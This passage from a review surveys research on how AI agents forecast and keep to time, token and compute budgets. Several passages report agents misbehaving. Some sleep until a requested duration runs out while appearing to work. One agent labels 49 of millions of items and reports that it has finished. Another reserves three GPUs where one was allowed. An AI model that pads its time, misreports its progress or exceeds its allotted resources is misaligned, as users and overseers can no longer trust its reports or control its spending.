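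The reader can also ask the agent for baseline results before it tries the new method. If the agent can't roughly reproduce an existing method's published performance, it isn't ready to test an improvement. The baseline must also leave room for improvement, because a test can't show that a new method is better if the old one already gets a perfect score.

Someone who has worked on the problem may know that the idea has already failed, which published papers often don't mention. Their doubts about cost deserve more weight than their interest in the idea, as the planner project showed.

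Finally, the proposal should say what the reader will learn if the method doesn't work. The jailbreak detector failed, but the agents had the data to find out why, and the explanation became the paper. The planner project had no such fallback, because its test could not have distinguished a good planner from a bad one.

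## Estimating and keeping time

One of Trehan and Chopra's projects failed partly because its plan allowed six hours for training that would have needed more than 100. To avoid mistakes like this, an agent has to forecast how long a task will take, judge during the work how much time has passed so that it can correct the plan, and work for the full time it is given. Researchers call this last skill duration-following. An agent can be good at one of these skills and poor at another.

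A language model has no internal clock. Unless a command's output includes the time, an agent's record may look the same whether the command took a second or an hour. Most agents can look up the time with a command, but they have to decide to do so. Models also can't observe their own speed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU, 8 seconds through a company's servers and 20 seconds on a home computer. The durations in a model's training data are mostly those of people doing tasks.

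### Forecasts for tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks, and then timed them. The tasks included summaries, essays, logic puzzles and coding tasks that ranged from printing "hello world" to writing a regular-expression engine. Most took a few seconds, and the longest took about 90 seconds.

GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, more often guessed too low, with median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78, so the paper's main finding, that forecasts are four to seven times too high, applies only to the OpenAI models. GPT-5 and GPT-4o also tended to give longer forecasts for longer tasks (the correlations were 0.55 and 0.35), while the open models' forecasts had no clear relation to the actual times.

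GPT-5's time forecasts looked more accurate when it was set to reason for longer. The median ratio of forecast to actual time was 7.8 at the lowest setting and 3.8 at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the extra reasoning, which made the tasks take longer and so brought the actual times closer to forecasts that were too high.

An agent that can't forecast a time in seconds might still know which of two tasks will take longer, which is often all it needs to plan the order of its work. To test this, Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder usually finished sooner. For example, writing a cache, labelled hard, took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled medium took 10.1. GPT-5 picked the longer task in only 2 of the 11 pairs, which suggests it was judging by apparent difficulty. The other models got 5 or 6 right, about what guessing would give.

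This result is weaker than it looks. A model that guessed would do as badly as GPT-5 about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four such models would is about 12%. In four of the pairs, the tasks also differed by less than a second, which hardly matters for planning.

Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six tasks that needed tools, such as debugging a project with several files, analysing data and building a web page. GPT-5 finished each task in 41 to 75 seconds. Five of its forecasts were six to ten times too high, and the sixth was 26 times too high. GPT-4o finished only two tasks. It ran for just over ten minutes on each of the other four, probably because it reached a time limit. Its forecasts for those four were between 0.4 and 2 times the actual time, but they were this close only because the agent got stuck.

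### Forecasts by late-2026 agents

These models are now old, and few people need a forecast for a ten-second task. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer agents on longer work, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks covered science questions, programming, office work on a computer, web research and the replication of machine-learning papers. They removed the benchmarks' time limits and used a timer the agent could not access. The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at their highest reasoning setting.

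For the forecasts, the agent was shown a task, asked "How long will it take you to complete this task", and told to answer in minutes. A fresh copy of the agent was then given the same task with no mention of time, and was timed as it worked.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko summarise the errors with a deviation factor. For each task, they divide the larger of the forecast and the actual time by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. They then take the geometric mean, which for two values is the square root of their product. If an agent forecasts 15 minutes for a task that takes 5, and 10 minutes for one that takes 40, the factors are 3 and 4, and the deviation is √12, or about 3.5. Dividing forecast by actual time instead gives 3 and 0.25, with a geometric mean of about 0.87. This second mean measures bias, and it is close to 1 here because the two large errors almost cancel.

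They also measure whether forecasts grow in proportion to the tasks, by fitting a line to the logarithms:

log T̂ = α + β log T + ε

Here T̂ is the forecast, T the actual time, α a constant and ε the remaining error. The slope β is 1 if a task that takes twice as long gets a forecast twice as long. Suppose two tasks take 5 and 80 minutes, and the agent forecasts 15 and 60. The tasks differ by a factor of 16 and the forecasts by a factor of 4, so β = log 4 / log 16 = 0.5. If the agent had forecast 15 and 240 minutes, β would be 1, even though both forecasts would be three times the actual time.

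| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Bias | Deviation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 |

The slopes are all close to 1, so these agents distinguish short jobs from long ones. Sol's main problem is that it consistently overestimates, and a user could remove much of this bias by dividing its forecasts by three. Sol's deviation would probably still be close to that of the other two agents. Fable's and Astra's forecasts have little bias, but they miss in both directions, which no fixed correction can remove.

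People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a tendency called the planning fallacy. The agents' overestimates may not carry over to research. Half of these tasks took the agents less than about 15 minutes, and most of that time was the agent's own work. In a research project, much of the time may go to waiting for replies or to training runs, whose length Trehan and Chopra's agents badly underestimated.

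Before building the full benchmark, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested older agents on ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of the programs, with slopes of only 0.24 and 0.19. Opus's average forecast looked accurate because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too high. The higher slopes in the later test may reflect better models, but the tasks also varied much more. Telling a science question from a day of programming is easier than telling one programming job from another, and the second comparison is closer to what a research plan needs.

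In another early test on ProgramBench, Claude Opus 5 and Sol could read the program's documentation or try things out in a sandbox before forecasting. Neither agent became consistently more accurate, and Sol's forecasts got longer. Looking over the materials therefore doesn't necessarily improve an agent's estimate, though timing a small part of the work should still help.

Recent models allow for being faster than people when they forecast their own time, though often not by enough, so their high forecasts can't come only from repeating the times people take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5 and Sol how long a skilled professional would need, Fable 5's answers were about four times as long as its forecasts for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of a programming language, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself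 and 240,000 minutes for a person.

### Judging how long the work took

The models Garikaparthi tested were also bad at estimating how long a finished task had taken, which should be easier than predicting it. They received no timestamps. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds on average for answers that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for answers that had taken 19. For the tool-using tasks that had taken GPT-4o ten minutes, it estimated 30 seconds or less.

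Ofengenden and Andriushchenko got much better answers from the late-2026 agents, and then looked for the reason. They took each agent's finished runs on 23 tasks and asked "How long did it take you to complete this task?" under five conditions, most of which left the agent with less to go on than the one before:

1. The agent continued from the end of its session and had a tool that reported the elapsed time.
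2. It had only its ordinary tools.
3. It had no tools, but could still consult the session's record.
4. A fresh copy of the model received a reconstructed transcript of the work, including the reasoning.
5. The fresh copy received the transcript without timestamps, other explicit references to time, or the model's hidden reasoning.

With the elapsed-time tool, the answers were almost exact. They changed little in the next three conditions, so the agents didn't need a clock as long as they had the full record. Without the time cues, Sol's deviation rose from 1.07 to 5.38. Fable's nearly doubled and Astra's grew two and a half times, both to about 2.6.

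The agents' good estimates therefore came largely from clues about time in their transcripts. Every transcript that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined contained such clues, such as a test report with its duration or a list of files with the times they were saved. Many agents searched for them.

The fifth condition, however, removed the agents' reasoning as well as clock readings. Ten of the 23 tasks were science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, on which an agent does little except reason, so removing the reasoning left hardly any record of the work. These questions account for most of the error for Sol and Astra. On the other 13 tasks, the deviations without time cues were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Agents can evidently estimate the time roughly from the amount of work in the transcript.

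*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models have some awareness of passing time, which they can infer from the number of tokens in a conversation. This ability varied with the models' size and reasoning skills. But agents' estimates of time may be no better than a simple count of events. In an early *AgentTime* study of Claude Code, the number of visible events in a transcript had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual time, compared with 0.86 for the agents' own estimates.

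On a long project, an agent's sense of elapsed time therefore depends on what remains in its record, and compaction can remove the timestamps. None of these studies tested this directly, but the fifth condition suggests how much accuracy an agent could lose.

### Working for a requested time

To test duration-following, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ended each task with an instruction to work for a full set period, such as 20 minutes, and to complete the task as well as possible in that time. They ran each task three times from scratch, with a different duration each time. Each duration was typically four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, so that the agent would sometimes have too little time and sometimes too much. Across all the tasks, the durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock, and nobody prompted them to continue if they stopped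 early.

In the table, "on time" means within 5% of the requested duration. The deviation compares the requested duration with the actual duration. The last column compares runs of the same task.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Deviation | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
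| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |

Astra mostly kept to the requested time, and when it missed, it usually ran slightly over on the shortest requests. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It usually ran over on each task's shortest request, and on the longest it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of the requested time. A user who asks Fable for an hour of work can often expect about 20 minutes.

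Fable responded more to the requested time on open-ended work, such as optimising a program or replicating a paper, where there is always something left to improve. On these tasks, a request 16 times longer made it work about 8.5 times longer. It still stopped well short of the requested time. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. These tasks resemble research more than the rest of the benchmark does, but there are few of them. Only three involve replicating a paper, and only four include requests longer than 8.3 hours.

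Since Fable and Astra ran in different scaffolds, the scaffold could have caused the difference. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko checked by running each model in the other's scaffold on 34 of the tasks. Fable finished on time in 1% of runs in Codex and 5% in Claude Code. Astra finished on time in 61% of runs in Codex and only 27% in Claude Code, but it still adjusted its working time to the request far more than Fable did in either scaffold. The main difference therefore comes from the model. Some of Astra's decline may be due to the outside service that connected it to Claude Code, where each step took about 25 seconds, which alone can make an agent late when it has 75 seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that training that emphasises following instructions about duration may teach models to control their working time, but they did not test the idea.

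Fable also tended to reason before checking the clock, and to count time only from that first check. On one chemistry question with a 75-second limit, it reasoned for 10 minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

### What agents did with the extra time

An agent that finishes on time may not have spent all of that time working. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that involved more than answering a question. In 11 of them, Astra was still changing the result or running a necessary job in the last fifth of the allotted time. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol slept in 3 of 13 such runs. Fable worked to the end in all four of its on-time runs, but four runs are too few to establish a pattern.

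When a user asks an agent to spend an hour on a ten-minute job, rechecking the work can be useful, and sleeping is reasonable if the agent tells the user. But a user who sees only that the agent took an hour can't tell whether it worked the whole time.

Asking the agents to work longer seldom improved their results. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet scores were higher on only 23% to 25% of tasks and unchanged on nearly two-thirds. Fable's results are weak evidence about the value of more time, because it hardly worked longer when asked. Astra worked about 12 times longer, and its score rose on 23% of tasks. Its score also fell on about 13%, so some of the gains were probably due to chance, especially since each agent tried each task only once per duration.

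Many of the tasks also have a single correct answer, which an agent either finds quickly or doesn't find at all. When a task has many parts, stopping early can lower the score a lot. On one office task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Most research is more like the office task than the science questions, so the overall figure probably understates how much a research agent loses by stopping early.

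### Knowing the time and acting on it

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) found that adding timestamps to an agent's record does little on its own to help the agent realise that information it looked up earlier may be out of date. The paper tests this with a dataset called TicToc.

The dataset covers 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules, which rarely change, to stock prices, which change by the second. In each conversation, the agent looks something up, and the user later asks a question that depends on it. The agent can then answer from what it already has or look the information up again. Each conversation has three versions, with different gaps before the later question. For stock prices, the gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours. At least five people judged what the agent should do in each case, and Cheng and colleagues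 kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

An agent's score is the average of two percentages: how often it looks things up when people think it should, and how often it refrains when people think it doesn't need to. An agent that always looks things up gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, as expected, since the models had no way to tell the three versions apart. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, and most looked things up more often whether or not they needed to. Stating the elapsed time outright, so that the models didn't have to subtract, added nothing for most models and at most four percentage points for the others. The models could do the subtraction, but they seldom took the time into account. Timestamps appeared in less than 4% of the Qwen3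 models' written reasoning.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a lot but did little for most other models. Training on the human judgements produced large gains in five small open models, even on scenarios they hadn't trained on. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In a research project, this weakness could lead an agent to plan Thursday's experiments around the GPUs that were free on Monday.

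*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) found that information about time can help more when a deadline is close. Two copies of GPT-5.1 had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told only the total time at the start, and in 32% when each message also stated the time left.

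The agents had enough time and skill to do much better. With a limit of five messages instead of a time limit, they reached a deal in 99% of negotiations, and in the timed negotiations they exchanged about seven messages on average. They could plan much better around turns, which they can count in the conversation, than around minutes, which they had no clock to measure. For an agent without a clock, a limit on experiments or attempts may work better than a limit on hours.

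### Using an agent's time estimates in a plan

Astra keeps to a requested duration with a deviation of 1.18, but its forecasts of how long tasks will take have a deviation of 2.9. If a user gives it six hours for a project, it will probably work, recheck or wait for about six hours. This doesn't show that the project needed six hours or could be done properly in that time, so the user still has to get an estimate from somewhere else.

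An agent's forecast can serve as a rough starting point. If Astra forecasts two hours, a typical miss would put the actual time at about 40 minutes or nearly six hours, and some misses will be larger. The forecast is accurate enough to distinguish a job that takes an afternoon from one that takes a month, but not to promise a result by the end of the day. Garikaparthi recommends basing estimates on a log of how long similar tasks actually took. The log should come from the same agent on the same machines, since both affect how long a task takes.

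Users can also help by saying whether a time is a target or a limit. An agent told to "work for six hours" may pad its work to fill the time, while one told to "finish within six hours" is allowed to stop early. To avoid both padding and an early stop, a user can set six hours as the maximum, say what a finished result must include, and ask the agent to report when it reached that point and what it did afterwards.

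## Estimating and allocating tokens, money and computing power

A time limit doesn't limit how many tokens or how much money and computing power an agent uses. Two agents that each work for an hour can use very different numbers of tokens, and a single command can order stock or reserve several GPUs. An agent therefore has to forecast how much of each resource it will need, notice when a forecast was wrong, and divide what it has among the parts of the job.

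### How token use grows

A scaffold sends the model the whole record again at every step, so the provider charges for the same text many times. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adds up costs by counting the text from each stretch of work again in every later call to the model. If an agent opens a 5,000-token file and then makes 35 more calls, the file adds 175,000 tokens of input. Providers usually charge less for text they have just processed, but they still charge for it.

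In a simple case, an agent starts with L tokens and each step adds g more. Over n calls, the total input is:

nL + g × n(n − 1)/2

If an agent starts with a context of 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 tokens with each call, and rereads the whole context every time, 20 calls use 580,000 input tokens and 40 calls use 1,960,000. Doubling the number of calls more than triples the tokens used, so an error in estimating the number of calls produces a proportionally larger error in the token estimate.

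The number of steps is hard to predict. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Human ratings of difficulty helped only a little in predicting token use. Of the problems that experts expected to take a developer over an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average problem rated under 15 minutes. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

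When Bai and colleagues let agents inspect the code and then predict their own token use, every model tended to underestimate it. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Asking for a range helps only if the range is wide enough. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time, but on a set of repeated tasks they contained it 53% of the time.

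Their own forecaster, a statistical model trained on records of past runs, reached 82%. Before a run started, its single best estimate was hardly better than the agent's. On the software problems, its average error in predicting GPT-5.4's total was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent. Once the run was under way, the forecaster's average error for the remaining tokens was 80,000 and the agent's was 126,000. The information needed for a good estimate mostly appears during the work, and the agent made less use of it than the forecaster did.

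### Asking for the remaining cost at every turn

Lin and colleagues built *BAGEN* to test whether agents can revise their estimates as they go. An agent first does a task without a limit, while the researchers record what each turn uses and whether the agent succeeds. They then show the same model the record up to the end of the first turn, with a summary of what it has used so far and a limit for the whole task. The model must give a lower and an upper bound on what it still needs, or answer "impossible" if it thinks it can no longer finish within the limit. The researchers repeat the question for every later turn except the last. They ask after the run is over so that the questions don't use up the agent's budget.

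For a run that succeeds, the score of each interval is its coverage times its tightness:

score = coverage × max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R)

Here L and H are the bounds, and R is what the rest of the run actually used. Coverage is 1 if R lies between the bounds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the rest of the run used 10,000 tokens and the agent estimated 8,000 to 12,000. The interval is 4,000 tokens wide, so the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An estimate of 8,000 to 9,900 scores 0, although it misses by only 100 tokens. An answer of "impossible" also scores 0, since the agent did finish.

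An estimate of 5,000 to 15,000 also scores 0, because the interval is as wide as the true amount. This is harsh when two runs of the same task often differ by a factor of two, since an honest forecaster may need a range that wide. Measuring the share of intervals that contain the true amount is more lenient, but a model can raise that share by giving uselessly wide ranges.

The tests covered four environments: the box-pushing puzzle, questions that require several searches, software problems, and the simulated warehouse, where the agent must stay within limits on money, time and storage space. The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3-235B.

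In all 20 pairings of a model with an environment, the estimates were too low more often than too high. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true amount, was highest for Gemini in the warehouse, at half. On the software problems, it ranged from 6.5% for Qwen to 44% for GPT-5.2.

Models that did a task well did not necessarily estimate its cost well. Opus solved the most software problems, but Gemini was better at judging whether a run would succeed, and GPT-5.2 gave better intervals. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and the quality of estimates. That figure is imprecise because only three of the environments have a success rate, which leaves 15 pairings. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the figure refers to intervals or feasibility judgments.

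The models were slow to detect failure. In runs that went on to fail, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and switched to rating it infeasible mainly in the last fifth. Late detection also wasted tokens in Bai and colleagues' software runs, where all eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi K2, the difference was about two million tokens per problem.

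*BAGEN* tests forecasting but doesn't test whether an agent can keep its token use within a limit. The agent does the original task without a limit and only afterwards has to judge whether it could have met one. An agent told at the start that it had 2,500 tokens might have reasoned more briefly.

In the warehouse, extrapolating from past spending was often as accurate as the models' estimates of total spending. For example, an agent that has spent $120 in three of 12 turns will spend another $360 if it continues at the same rate. A user can do this calculation from a spending log and compare it with the agent's estimate. The models were usually better than extrapolation at predicting how much storage space they would need.

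### Stopping early, and training agents to estimate

Even flawed estimates can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model answered "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% of answers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
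| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It could save this much even though the models recognised failure so late, because it ends a run at the first "impossible", even if the model would have become optimistic again a turn later. The savings were largest in the warehouse and on the software problems, and close to zero on the search questions, which took only a few turns. The warehouse results may not apply to ordinary failures, because the researchers created those failures by setting targets that the recorded run had missed.

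Stopping a run automatically is riskier in research, where a false alarm may mean losing days of work. A scaffold could instead pause the agent and let a person decide whether to continue.

Training improved the yes-or-no judgment more than the estimates of amounts. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples from a simpler version of the box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy at judging whether it could still finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the untrained model probably did badly partly because of the answer format. Its intervals contained the true amount 10.5% of the time before training, and 47% of the time after training on examples followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed, with the model either learning to answer "impossible" every time or giving answers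 in an invalid format.

The same method worked better in the warehouse, where coverage reached 78.5%, but coverage stayed at zero on the software problems. Models trained in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested in another. A model trained to estimate the resources that puzzles need is therefore unlikely to estimate well what a research project needs.

### Too many minutes but too few tokens

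These underestimates are compatible with *AgentTime*, in which late-2026 agents usually forecast too many minutes, because an agent can underestimate tokens and overestimate time on the same job. Suppose it expects to make 20 calls of 45 seconds each but makes 40 calls of 15 seconds. It will forecast 15 minutes for a job that takes 10. With the figures from the earlier example, it will also forecast 580,000 tokens for a job that uses 1,960,000.

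The studies also differ in what the models had to forecast. The *AgentTime* agents forecast the total minutes for a wide mix of tasks before starting. Bai and colleagues asked mostly 2025 models to forecast total tokens on software problems, counting text again each time the model reread it. Lin and colleagues stated a limit and asked early-2026 models partway through a task how many more tokens they needed, counting each piece of text once.

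Rereading can't fully explain the underestimates, since *BAGEN* found them without counting it. The timing of the question can't either, because a pilot for *BAGEN* also found underestimates at the start of a task. One guess is that training data may play a part, since it is full of the times people take but probably contains few token counts for agents. None of these studies asked the same agent to forecast both minutes and tokens for the same tasks, and none tested token forecasts by the newest agents or for a project lasting several days. Until someone runs those tests, asking an agent for the two forecasts separately is safer than working out one from the other.

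### Dividing one budget among several problems

Even with a perfect estimate of the total resources a project needs, a researcher must decide how to divide them. GPU hours spent on tuning a new method are not available for the baseline. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how models divide a budget by giving them six problems and one budget for all of them. The problems came from mathematics, programming or abstract puzzles. Each set contained three easy, two medium and one hard problem, in random order and without labels. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used when it had no limit. Models without tools had a budget of output tokens, and agents had a budget of actions, such as running a program.

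The researchers also ran the models on each problem separately, several times at each of several budgets. They then used the results to calculate which division of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. In 72 comparisons across six models, the calculated division beat the model's own in 71 and tied in one. The size of the gap varied widely. With tools and the tighter budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.6 of six programming problems, compared with 4.9 under the calculated division. In mathematics under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.8's division did as well as the calculated one.

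The calculation has an unfair advantage because it uses results from earlier runs to determine which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each would use. Dividing the budget equally requires no such knowledge. With the looser budget, equal shares would have beaten the model's own division for at least three of the six models without tools. (The paper reports three in its abstract and four in its results.) But this comparison also favors equal shares, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded successful attempt fits within the problem's share.

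Two results are more direct evidence that the models divided their budgets badly. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budget levels, even though the problems were in random order. When the budget was tight, the models used 21% to 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 17%.

In one run, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions to solve six programming problems and used them all on one. It noted the limit and started with the third problem, which was one of the easy ones. It spent five actions writing and rewriting a program and three more repairing files and compilation errors. The ninth action produced a program that compiled, and the tenth tested it, but the program was wrong, so the agent scored 0 of 6. It had previously solved four of the other five problems individually in two actions each, so eight actions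 could have earned 4 of 6. Each repair was a sensible response to the latest error, but the agent never considered whether its remaining actions would be better spent on another problem.

With a looser budget, models more often gave up on a problem too early. Under the tight budget, when a model missed a problem that the calculated division would have solved, the most common cause for four of the six models was having spent the budget on other problems. Under the looser budget, the most common cause for four models was starting a problem but stopping before submitting an answer. An agent can therefore use too much of its budget on one part of a project and give up too soon on another.

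Wang and colleagues had three of the models take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. In programming, the average score rose from 2.6 to 4.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2.0 to 2.9 for GLM-5.2 and from 1.0 to 1.6 for Hy-3. In mathematics and abstract puzzles, the rule helped some models and hurt others. The researchers attribute this difference to feedback, since compiling or testing a program quickly shows whether it is worth more effort, while a brief look at a mathematics problem may show very little. A research agent could similarly run every condition at a small scale before running any in full, provided the small runs are informative.

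### Running out before delivering

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a job they can complete only by planning around their budget. The agent has to label between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, for example by judging whether a product matches a shopper's search. It has ten hours, one GPU and 5 million tokens. With at most about two tokens per item, it can't read them all, so it has to write a program or train a small model to label them.

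Ten models attempted three such tasks twice each. The software cut off 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time, and their instructions included a warning about the cut-off. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight. In one run, it reasoned that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that called the model thousands of times, and soon ran out of tokens. Checking the remaining budget isn't enough if the agent doesn't estimate how many tokens a command will use before starting it.

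Some agents budgeted very well. On the shopping task, Claude Opus 5 spent an average of $26 and scored about 82% of what it did when it read items one at a time. Reading every item that way would have cost about $17,000.

To find out how much the limit mattered, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without it. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the other weak results had different causes. After the reruns, 47 of the 60 results still fell clearly short of what the same model achieved by reading items directly, compared with 48 before. One Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agent opened the input file, saw the first 49 lines, and ignored a notice that the display had been cut short. It labelled 49 items out of millions and reported that it had finished, with about 4.95 million tokens left.

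A fixed script also did surprisingly well. It spent its 5 million tokens having a cheap model label about 6,600 to 12,800 random items, depending on the task, then trained two small models on the labels. The better of the two beat 31 of the 60 agent runs. An agent could similarly protect itself against an empty result by first saving a complete set of rough labels, then spending the rest of its budget improving them.

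### GPU hours left unused

In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a job based on a real project at the software company Oracle. The agents had up to 12 GPU hours to train a small model to turn plain-English questions into database queries, and the customer set targets for accuracy, valid queries and speed. Only two of the eight main runs met all three targets.

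In one run, a planning agent scheduled nearly ten of the 12 budgeted hours, including 8.3 for training. The agent that carried out the plan used 4.5 hours, including 2.3 for training. It also reserved three GPUs at a time, although the job allowed one and the plan didn't specify more. Each elapsed hour therefore counted as three GPU hours, so the full budget would have lasted four hours instead of 12. Neither the plan nor the checks before each command accounted for this.

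In a similar run in which a single agent did both the planning and the work, a stopping rule ended training. The agents could have used the remaining hours to compare starting models systematically, which they never did, or to try another type of training, since all eight runs used the same one. It is unclear whether such comparisons would have rescued the failed runs, one of which missed only its speed target. Agents on the two six-day research projects also left much of their budgets unspent.

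In another run, the agent skipped a final test because of a misunderstanding about what the 12-hour limit covered. The limit was meant for training, and the agent's plan budgeted the final tests separately. But the software that controlled the GPUs applied one deadline to every command, including tests. Near the end, the agent calculated that it had 1,184 seconds left and that the test needed about 3,000. The researchers later ran the test themselves on the model the agent had saved.

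The agent did the subtraction correctly but counted the test against the wrong budget. The people who set up the run are partly responsible, because their instructions gave a separate allowance for speed tests on ordinary processors but didn't mention final tests on a GPU. Liu and colleagues recommend stating the hardware and the scope of the budget explicitly. Here, that would have meant telling the agent that it had 12 GPU hours for training, could reserve one GPU at a time, and had a separate allowance for the final tests.

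## Scaling down and changing course: two six-day research projects

Even with good estimates, researchers usually have to change their plan once results come in. When an early test fails, they must decide whether the idea or the test was bad. If they make the project smaller, they have to keep the parts needed to answer the question. In summer 2026, a group called CRUX gave two agents six days each to answer an open question in AI research and recorded in detail how they made these decisions.

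CRUX stands for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. Its members come from government, universities and nonprofits, according to *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an essay that introduces the group. In its first experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in the App Store. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

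### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They choose a strong paper that isn't public yet, give its main question to an agent, and ask the people who wrote the original to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

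Other tests of research agents lack some of these advantages. Verifiable tasks leave out the open-ended part of research. Some developers send agents' papers to conferences for blind review, but the decisions depend partly on luck. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

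The first question, which Kirgis and colleagues call Personas, came from David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris at the UK AI Security Institute. A language model's persona is its stable pattern of behaviour. Africa and Voudouris wanted to know whether researchers can split personas into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent also had to test whether the traits affected some behaviour that the agent hadn't trained the model on.

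Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto provided the second question, about TabPFN. This model takes table rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows, without further training. If the new rows differ from the old ones, its accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that detects a real drop in accuracy but ignores harmless changes in the data. The alarm couldn't use the correct answers for the new rows, and it had to exploit something specific to this kind of model.

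The authors gave no hints about promising approaches, but they helped set budgets large enough for a serious attempt. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at a very high reasoning setting, in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 to pay for its own use of the model, separate credits for renting GPUs, a Linux machine and full internet access. Each could check its remaining money and time at any time, and could start subagents, which are further copies of the model with their own tasks and a fresh context. One subagent acted as a NeurIPS reviewer and saw only the finished paper. The agents could also get reviews from three outside AI tools.

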